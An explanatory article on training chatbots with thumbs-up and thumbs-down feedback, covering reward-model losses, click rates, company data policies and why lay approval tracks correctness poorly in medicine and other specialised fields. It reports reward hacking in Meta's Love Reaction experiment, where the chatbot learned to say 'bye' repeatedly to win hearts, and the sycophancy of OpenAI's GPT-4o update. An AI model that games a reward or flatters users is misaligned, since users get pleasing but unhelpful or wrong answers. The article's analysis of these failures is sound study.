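# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a training signal for chatbots, and its limits in specialised fields

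## What a thumbs click records and how companies use it

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer so users can approve or reject it. The companies that run the chatbots record these clicks and the conversations around them. They use this thumbs data to compare models and find faults, and some also train new models on it.

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot says yes, suggests a dose and advises taking it with food. That is wrong, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. But the answer reads well and the user knows no pharmacology, so they click thumbs-up. The company now has a record of the user's sincere approval of a wrong answer. The answer is a plausible error, meaning that the person reading it cannot tell it from a right one. These errors matter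 most in specialised fields such as medicine, law, finance and software, where judging an answer takes training or evidence that most askers lack. How much can a company learn from such clicks about whether its chatbot is right?

### What the company stores, and why

A click is a single bit of information, and most of its value comes from what the company stores with it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for users of its chatbot Claude, the company keeps the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Many products also open a short form after the click, where the user can pick a category such as "inaccurate" or type a comment. A company that wants to compare models must also log which version wrote the answer. The conversation is more useful than the click for checking facts later, because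 a pharmacist who read it would spot the warfarin error at once, while the click alone would be misleading.

Companies usually compare models with an A/B test, in which some users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes running such tests on a small number of ChatGPT users before a launch and looking at aggregate thumbs clicks, usage patterns and users' choices between two answers. The new model looks better if it gets a larger share of thumbs-ups, but that share alone doesn't show whether users liked its accuracy or its tone.

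Companies also use clicks to find faults. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google has specially trained teams read feedback from users of its Gemini chatbot to identify and address the problems they raise. How well this works depends on what a thumbs-down means, and often nobody knows. Au (2026), in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, draws on two decades of collecting feedback on many kinds of software. When researchers asked users about a negative click, their reasons ranged from disliking the look of a response to anger at a different company's product, and some had simply misread the scale. In Au's experience, most such buttons never lead to an improvement. A search for faults that starts from thumbs-downs would also miss the warfarin answer, because its reader was happy with it.

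### How ratings enter training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not make it answer questions reliably. The company therefore trains it further on example answers, which OpenAI takes from human writers or from existing models. This second stage, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar answers more likely.

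Examples run out, though, and people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. So companies collect ratings of the model's own answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people will rate new ones. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to look at each answer, which makes the method cheap to run at scale. It also means that the reward model can pass on its raters' blind spots. If they reliably approved answers like the one about ibuprofen, it would learn to score such answers highly.

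In practice the reward has several sources. OpenAI mentions whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, and points out that the relative weight of these signals shapes the model that comes out. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how. Let a fraction *w* of the total score come from predicted approval and the rest from a check of correctness:

score = (1 − *w*) × correctness + *w* × approval

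Suppose the wrong answer about ibuprofen has correctness 0 and approval 0.9, while the right answer, which disappoints the user, has correctness 1 and approval 0.6. The wrong answer then scores 0.9*w* and the right one 1 − 0.4*w*, so the wrong one scores higher only if *w* exceeds about 0.77. That is reassuring if the correctness check works. But if nothing in training can tell which answer is correct, both get the same correctness score, and the wrong answer scores higher at any *w* above zero.

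OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, also lists thumbs clicks among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models in general.

### Feedback from other sources

Thumbs data is only one kind of human judgement used to build a chatbot, and much of the rest comes from paid reviewers. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media obtained internal documents about one such programme at OpenAI. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Their written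 instructions are to look for accurate help in a clear and suitably warm style. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, summarising the same investigation, reports that contractors rate answers from 1 to 7 and that one reviewer was paid more than $50 an hour.

These contractors have instructions, time and several answers to compare, none of which the person with the sore back had. But they don't necessarily have a pharmacist's training, and not all of them take the care they are paid to take. A follow-up by Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that some OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors and that employers had dismissed several people for letting AI do their rating. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. One person's sabotage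 is little evidence about the average rating, but companies evidently still have to check that the ratings they pay for reflect real judgement.

In a side-by-side choice, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The choice therefore depends on how the answers differ, whereas a thumbs-down may express annoyance at a hard topic or an unwelcome fact. If both answers are wrong, the rater can still pick the more fluent one.

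Companies also infer implicit feedback from what users write or do next, such as thanking the chatbot, rephrasing the question or leaving. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which labelled messages by hand in two public collections of chatbot conversations, found that negative feedback is frequent in users' later messages and positive feedback is rare. Users who get what they wanted tend to move on without commenting.

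### What the companies' policies allow

Whether an ordinary conversation can be used for training depends first on the account. OpenAI states in *Data controls in ChatGPT* that data sharing is on for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts until the user turns it off. Google says the matching Gemini setting, Keep Activity, is on by default for users aged 18 or over. Microsoft trains on consumer Copilot conversations unless the user opts out, but it excludes minors, people who are not signed in, and users in a few countries, including Brazil and South Korea. Anthropic uses chats for training if the user allows it.

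For organisations, OpenAI reverses this default and does not train on material from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from the interface that software developers use, unless the customer opts in. A hospital pharmacist's clicks at work are therefore probably less likely to be used for training than a patient's clicks at home, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn about drug interactions.

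A click can also override an opt-out. If a user has turned training off and then clicks a thumb, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including any uploaded files and data from connected apps in them. It keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account, and may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users have rated. When Microsoft announced its own plans in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, it gave the example that its models can learn from thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs in aggregate.

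OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out models, has a thumbs-down button but no thumbs-up. If an organisation opts in to sharing, its members see the button and can use it to send the conversation up to that point, including files.

These policies allow a company to train on rated conversations, but they don't specify how often it does so or how much weight it gives the thumbs rating.

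### How often people click

Users rarely click a thumb, according to the published figures. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives the most detailed count, for Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google built for its own engineers. Between March and May 2025, a random sample of 372 regular users produced about 36,000 turns in some 6,300 conversations. They clicked a thumb on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of the conversations. The rate was low even though these were professionals using their own employer's tool. Nam and colleagues attribute it to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work.

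The rate is similar for Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users gave thumbs feedback on less than 2% of the reports that Asta wrote. Au says rates below 1% are common for software in general. None of these rates is for a mass-market chatbot, where people ask about different things and may click for different reasons. Still, at a rate of 0.6%, a large company would get six million clicks from a billion answers.

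People do give feedback when they have agreed to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations in a trial of an AI agent for clinical genomics, the analysis of patients' DNA. The participants were following a procedure that asked for feedback after each completed analysis, so the ratio of 86% doesn't indicate how much feedback a button would collect without such a request.

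Because users clicked the thumbs so rarely, both product teams looked for implicit feedback instead. The Asta team chose to track clicks on the links in a report. Readers clicked links in at least 15% of the reports from its paper-finding tool, and these clicks predicted return visits better than a thumbs-up did. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer in Cider Chat. It labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, so this signal was more than 13 times as frequent as the thumbs. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the automatic label matched theirs in 75% of cases. However, more feedback of this kind would not have revealed the warfarin error. Nam and colleagues caution that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one.

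### A study of the buttons themselves

Part of the noise in thumbs data comes from the design of the buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined that design in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay. They first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, rated the feedback tools of a dozen products against 11 criteria such as clear wording and ease of navigation. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype in one-hour video interviews.

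Most of the faults were mundane, and several affect what a click can mean. Some products hid the buttons until the user hovered over the answer. Nearly all invited negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback or the reasons for it. Some sent the vote before the user had seen any notice of what would happen to it. Even when the feature was simple, users disagreed about whether they were rating the text in front of them or the feature as a whole. The eBay employees had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", so a company's count of inaccuracy reports may include answers that were only irrelevant.

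The prototype showed the thumbs in plain view. A click opened a form with eight optional preset complaints, including "inaccurate or unrealistic", and an optional comment box. A thank-you message then gave users a few seconds to withdraw their feedback. Most participants liked the presets and thought they made someone more likely to act on the report. Many expected the company to receive the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it, but only two thought of data they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history.

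Participants were least confident using the presets for legal, copyright and privacy problems, because they doubted that they or other users could recognise a violation. Frik and colleagues recommended a single category beginning with the word "potential", so that users don't feel they have to give a legal opinion. This is a sensible change to the form, but it doesn't make users any better at recognising violations.

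Frik and colleagues ran their test with 13 eBay customers aged 36 to 70, enough to find confusing labels but too few to estimate how common the confusion is. They gave each participant a scenario in which the AI had already gone wrong, for instance by being inaccurate or offensive, and watched how the participant reported it. The test therefore doesn't show whether people notice plausible errors, such as the one the warfarin user would have needed someone to point out.

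## How clicks are turned into a training signal

A company can use its clicks to train a reward model or to adjust the chatbot directly. Both methods have to handle unpaired data, because each click rates only one answer to one prompt. When the warfarin user approves the answer about ibuprofen, the company doesn't learn how that user would have rated the correct answer, because they never saw it.

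### Training a reward model to predict the click

Engineers first put the thumbs data in a table. Each row holds the conversation up to the user's latest prompt (*x*), the chatbot's answer (*y*) and a label (*s*), which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that produces a single number, *u*. The logistic function σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)) converts *u* into the probability of a thumbs-up. This means *u* is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a thumbs-up to that of a thumbs-down. A *u* of 0 means a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, and a *u* of 2.2 means 90%.

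Training then lowers the binary cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each click:

loss = −[*s* log σ(*u*) + (1 − *s*) log(1 − σ(*u*))]

Since *s* is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms counts in any row. If the user clicked thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 when the model predicted 90% and 2.30 when it predicted 10%. Across many rows, the average loss is lowest when the predictions match the real approval rates. Even a model that predicts approval perfectly can therefore give a dangerous answer a high score if users tend to approve of it.

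In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this loss at Meta to train models that predict how people will react to the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained separate models for thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, heart emojis, written feedback and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes.

### How learning from pairs differs

When a rater has compared two answers to the same prompt, engineers normally use a different loss. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that ranks competitors from the results of their matches. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B). The loss is

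loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected))

Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected answer's score. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything the prompt adds equally to both cancels out.

Cross-entropy on single clicks has no such cancellation. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-ups will come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-downs mostly from coding prompts. Suppose users approve 95% of a chatbot's poems and 60% of its answers about drugs. A reward model that outputs 0.95 for every poem and 0.60 for every drug answer has cut its loss considerably, but it can't rank one drug answer above another. Nie and colleagues found this problem in their models.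 The ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, and the models learned to recognise the use instead of the quality of the answer.

The cancellation in the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the scores without a fixed zero. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that training determines a score only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 can mean different things on different prompts. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for hard prompts by looking for low average scores. Longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality, and the search returned four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

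*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that every answer has a fixed value and that each rater judges this value with a personal bias. The differences between biases must follow a particular bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Individual quirks average out under these assumptions, but the reward model will treat a mistake that most raters share as part of the answer's value.

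Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry form, since training the chatbot only requires the reward model to put answers in the right order. They say an ordinary classifier that labels single answers good or bad can do that too, so unpaired clicks can be used to train it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), tested how much accuracy is lost without pairs. They took a public set of paired preferences from Anthropic, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers with cross-entropy was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap shrank as the training data grew.

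Real clicks are harder to learn from than these labels. The rater behind each label had seen both answers, while a user clicking a thumb has seen only one. The answer to keep from each pair was also chosen at random, so the label did not depend on the prompt, and recognising the type of question did not help the reward model predict it.

### When a click follows a long conversation

Developers also have to work out what prompted a click, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose the chatbot asks whether the user takes any other medicines, misreads the reply, and three messages later recommends ibuprofen. The user clicks thumbs-up on the last message. The click may reflect that message, the chatbot's patient tone throughout, or relief that the conversation is over.

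The simplest solution is to give every part of the conversation the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes how, when AI agents receive one reward at the end of a task, this credits useful questions, errors and later repairs equally. That reward is based on whether the task succeeded, and the problem remains even if it is perfectly accurate. A thumbs-up has the same problem and may also be inaccurate.

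The alternative, crediting only the message that was clicked, also distorts the signal. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Their thumbs model therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. In the warfarin case, the user needed a clarifying question about other medicines. The Meta team also found that users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and that its models relied too heavily on how happy the user had seemed in earlier messages.

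Researchers have tried using a language model to divide the credit more finely. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used recorded video calls between pairs of people, which averaged about 159 turns. After each call, participants rated how positive they had felt. A language model read the transcript and one person's rating, then divided that rating among the other person's remarks, with the shares adding up to the total. One version also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice. A smaller reward model then learned to predict the shares from text alone. Human evaluators preferred the resulting conversations to those from older ways of splitting a reward. But because the ratings measure how the listener felt, a wrong remark that pleased the listener is likely to get a generous share.

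### Training the chatbot directly on good and bad labels

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is slow and often unstable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, uses pairs of answers to train the chatbot directly to be more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad on each answer instead of pairs.

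The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. KTO borrows the shape of that theory:

*r* = log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))

value of a good answer = λ_good × σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_bad × σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

loss = the average of (λ − value), using the λ that matches the label

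Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the chatbot in training would write answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same probability for a copy frozen before this training began. So *r* starts at zero and becomes positive as the chatbot becomes more likely to write that answer. The loss falls when *r* rises for a good answer or drops for a bad one.

The reference point *z*₀ measures how far the chatbot has drifted overall from the frozen copy. In theory it is the average of *r* over the answers the chatbot would write itself. Computing that is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's answer, averaging *r* over these mismatched pairs and replacing any negative result with zero. Subtracting *z*₀ keeps the chatbot from improving through crude changes that raise the probability of good answers but also cause general drift,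 so it has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

β sets how quickly the curve σ flattens. With the common setting of 0.1 and both weights at 1, the loss on a good answer starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.27 when *r* is 10 above the reference point and to less than 0.01 when *r* is 50 above it, after which the example has almost no effect on training.

The weights λ_good and λ_bad compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. If a chatbot gets nine thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, each thumbs-down should count six to nine times as much as a thumbs-up. They suggest giving bad examples even more weight where avoiding harm matters more than producing good answers, as in preventing toxic language. The same would presumably apply to advice on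 drug interactions.

Because the curve is flat at both ends, KTO nearly ignores a label that strongly contradicts what the chatbot has learned so far. That is useful when the label is a mistaken click, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. They also prove that when raters disagree about two answers and both weights are equal, a KTO update favours the majority's choice, whereas DPO can in bad cases favour the minority's. The majority is probably a good guide in casual conversation, but probably not when the majority are patients and the minority are pharmacists.

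In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model solved 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still solved 50.0% when trained with KTO on only one answer to each prompt. With another model, the researchers could discard 90% of the good examples and KTO still outperformed DPO. However, they made their labels by splitting existing preference pairs, calling the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. As in Meta's test with Anthropic's data, none of the labels came from thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks.

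Jung and colleagues, who worked at the Korean company Kakao Brain, showed why single labels can replace pairs at all. Write *a* for the chosen answer's reward and *b* for the rejected answer's. Then

−log σ(*a* − *b*) < −log σ(*a*) − log σ(−*b*)

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is the cross-entropy loss on the two answers taken separately, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The inequality holds because (1 + e^(−*a*))(1 + e^*b*) equals 1 + e^(*b* − *a*) plus two positive terms.

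Binary Classifier Optimization also corrects for differences in the mix of prompts between thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. A small classifier uses only the prompt to estimate how much more often such prompts appear among the thumbs-ups than among the thumbs-downs. If writing prompts are four times as common among the thumbs-ups, each thumbs-down on a writing prompt counts four times. This makes the mix of prompts comparable across the two groups, but it doesn't correct mistaken clicks.

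Both methods remain in use. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares them as ways of learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the KTO loss to code, with labels that come from running the program.

### Meta's experiment with Love Reactions

Han and colleagues give the fullest public account of how a chatbot is retrained on users' clicks. They worked with Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, and began by choosing which click to learn from. Among new users, a share of heart emojis that was ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The team chose the heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction and which users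 leave by pressing and holding a message. This was a reasonable choice for a company that wants people to come back, but return visits are weak evidence that the answers were right.

Users left a Love Reaction on about 0.1% of messages. These messages tended to come in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often ended a chat warmly. The team built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with a Love Reaction to 10%. Each example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and a label: 1 for a Love Reaction, 0 for none. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with cross-entropy loss to predict the label, and named this reward model P[Love].

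The zeros are a weak point because most people who like an answer don't react to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats an observed reaction as the product of two hidden variables: whether the user liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act on it. If users like half of all messages and react to one in 500 of those they like, the reaction rate is 0.1%, and nearly half of the zeros are messages that users liked.

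People react to some messages more readily than others, which can distort the ranking of answers. If satisfied users were equally likely to react to every message, low reaction rates would shrink every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But suppose 90% of users like a factual answer and one in 1,000 of those leaves a heart, while 60% like a farewell and five in 1,000 of those leave one. The farewell gets hearts at more than three times the rate, so it looks like the better message.

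Wang and colleagues propose training two predictors together, one for whether a user likes an answer and one for how likely the user is to react. An answer without a reaction then counts partly as positive and partly as negative, in proportion to the estimated odds. They prove that this removes the bias if those estimates are right. They tested the method on datasets with known ratings, hiding labels to imitate missing reactions. A real click log doesn't show which answers users liked without reacting, so a company would find it hard to check the estimates.

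### What the resampling does to the scores

Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% makes training much more efficient, because at the natural rate a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) made the classic case for this kind of sampling, using data on wars. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 yearly records for pairs of countries involved a war. King and Zeng showed that researchers could keep all of those records and a small random sample of the rest with little loss. The predicted probabilities then need correcting.

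The size of the correction follows from Bayes' rule. For any message,

odds of a heart = (likelihood of this message among those with hearts ÷ its likelihood among the rest) × (number with hearts ÷ number without)

Random resampling changes only the last factor, from 1/999 in live traffic to 1/9 in the training set, which is 111 times as large. Every log-odds that the reward model learns is therefore too high by log 111, or about 4.7. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) gives the same correction as minus the logarithm of the share of negatives kept, which is 9/999 here. If that share varied with the kind of message, the shift would vary too.

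Subtracting 4.7 from the log-odds of a prediction converts it to a live probability. A prediction of 10% becomes 0.1%, 50% becomes 0.9%, and 90% becomes 7.5%. The order stays the same, and *Stagewise Boosting Distributional Regression* (2024) proves that resampling changes only the constant term in logistic regression. The resampling therefore didn't favour any kind of answer. However, the raw scores should not be read as forecasts. For example, the original chatbot's average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts was 0.022, about 22 times the live reaction rate.

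### What happened when Meta trained on the score

Han and colleagues tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period and found that it predicted hearts well, with an AUROC of 0.85. This means that a randomly chosen message with a heart had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one without, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so part of that success may come from detecting the kind of chat in which people leave hearts.

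A second test was closer to how a company would use the model. P[Love] scored the answers that ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, gave to 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in reaction rates that Meta had measured in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but the correlation is strong enough for a company to use the score to spot a version that users will like less before releasing it. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it mainly captures a positive tone.

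Meta then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on a weighted mix of three rewards. Two came from models trained on expert annotators' paired judgements, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). The third was P[Love], with a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. Meta then gave each version to a random group of users and collected at least a million prompts per group.

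| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live Love Reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent although one person can send many. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

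The helpfulness score fell as hearts rose, by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. This score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy. Still, users were rewarding the chatbot more often while trained annotators would probably have rated it lower. P[Love] also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart in response to a refusal. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little effect, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

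The "bye" figures show reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one when a conversation ends. The chatbot therefore learned to say "bye" more often. The aggressive version said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish, and one high-scoring reply answered a greeting with a farewell. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. Both versions also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline. Many of those questions were probably polite offers of more help, but a chatbot that has learned to end conversations is less likely to ask what other medicines someone takes.

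As a remedy, the team suggests rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the scores together. Nie and colleagues were more cautious with Meta's social chatbots. They judged models of user reactions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used the thumbs-up model only to help rank candidate answers for the training set. One version of their chatbot won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, according to a reward model, but a measure of how much people used it fell by 2.9%. After that, they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

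Han and colleagues also examined whether P[Love] could recognise a correct answer. They found that users had given hearts to encouraging replies and warm endings, but also to factual answers they seemed to believe were correct. P[Love] was nevertheless poor at separating factual answers from non-factual ones, though the team gives no figure for this. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving the chatbot's tone or style. A model of thumbs-up feedback could do somewhat better, since a thumbs-up may be less emotional than a heart.

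## Why approval is not the same as correctness

People approve of answers for many reasons besides correctness, so Meta's reward model could predict heart reactions well without identifying correct answers.

Approval is a user's favourable verdict on an answer, for any reason. An answer is correct if it is true, or does what the user asked, by the standards of its field. It is plausible to a reader who can't find anything wrong with it. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the answer, while correctness doesn't depend on how anyone reacts. The answer that told a patient on warfarin they could take ibuprofen was plausible to the patient but would have alarmed a pharmacist.

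A thumbs-down may mean that the user found an error or just disliked the style, and written feedback often shows which. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a language model sorts users' written criticisms, and human annotators check its work against a set of guidelines. Under the guidelines, pointing out a factual error, a logical flaw or a safety issue is relevant to everyone. Asking for a shorter answer or disliking the tone counts as a personal preference, and acting on it might make the chatbot worse for other people.

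### Two approval rates

Two numbers describe how well a rater's approval tracks correctness. The true approval rate, *a*, is the probability that the rater approves a correct answer. The false approval rate, *b*, is the probability that they approve a wrong one. A perfect rater would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Real raters have a lower *a* because some correct answers are unwelcome or badly written, and a higher *b* because some wrong answers are plausible.

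If a fraction *c* of all answers is correct, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an approved answer is correct and the probability that a disapproved answer is wrong:

P(correct | approved) = *ca* / [*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*]

P(wrong | disapproved) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

In this invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about medicines, and 800 are correct. Lay raters, who have no training in the field, and expert raters, who are qualified in it, both judge all the answers.

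| | Lay raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| True approval rate, *a* | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| False approval rate, *b* | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Correct answers approved | 720 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong answers approved | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Correct share of approved answers | 81.8% | 95% |
| Wrong share of disapproved answers | 33.3% | 80% |

Of all the answers, 80% were correct, compared with 81.8% of those that lay raters approved, so a company that kept only the approved answers would hardly improve its collection. This is because a lay thumbs-up multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by an *a*/*b* of only 1.125, compared with 4.75 for an expert thumbs-up. A thumbs-down multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), which is 2 for the lay raters and 16 for the experts. A lay thumbs-down is therefore stronger evidence than a lay thumbs-up, even though two-thirds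 of the answers that lay raters reject are correct.

The same two rates determine what a company can learn from an A/B test. The share of answers that raters approve is

approval = *b* + *c*(*a* − *b*)

If a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, expert approval rises from 80% to 87.5%, but lay approval rises only from 88% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting these changes, the company would need, by the usual rule of thumb, fewer than 400 expert clicks per version but about 16,000 lay clicks. Collecting 16,000 clicks would take about 2.7 million answers at the 0.6% click rate that Nam and colleagues found at Google.

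A large company can collect that many. The harder problem is that a different change could produce the same result. If the new model were no more accurate than the old one but wrote more smoothly, so that *b* rose from 0.80 to 0.85, lay approval would again go from 88% to 89%. The company can't tell from the clicks alone whether it has halved its errors or made them more convincing.

### What a reward model learns from unlimited clicks

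More data makes a reward model better at predicting approval. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predictions match the real approval rates, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data will predict exactly those rates. Correctness affects the score only as far as it affects approval.

How much a reward model can learn about correctness from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks depends on the gap between how often raters approve correct answers and how often they approve wrong ones. If lay raters approve 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, a reward model that learned those rates would score correct answers slightly higher. If the two rates are equal, correct and wrong answers get the same average score, so the model can't learn from the clicks which answers are correct.

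Users can also approve a wrong answer more often than the right one. For example, 70% of users might approve a cautious right answer to a question, while 85% approve a confident wrong one. With ten clicks on each, the right answer would get more thumbs-ups by luck about 14% of the time. With a thousand clicks on each, that would almost never happen, and the reward model would reliably score the wrong answer higher.

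A company could miss this if it measured *a* and *b* only across all its traffic. Suppose 90% of questions are everyday ones, with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.30, and 10% are specialised, with *a* = 0.70 and *b* = 0.85. If the chatbot is equally accurate on both, the overall rates are 0.88 and about 0.36. Those rates would suggest a fairly good rater, even though users approve wrong answers more often than right ones on the specialised questions.

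Comparing the reward model with another measure of human preference might not expose the fault either. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their predictions of thumbs-ups correlated highly with the scores of a reward model trained on people's preferences, which is some evidence that both measured the same thing. But if the people whose preferences they reflect can't recognise a wrong answer about a drug, the two scores can agree and both be wrong.

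### Whether many raters cancel out each other's errors

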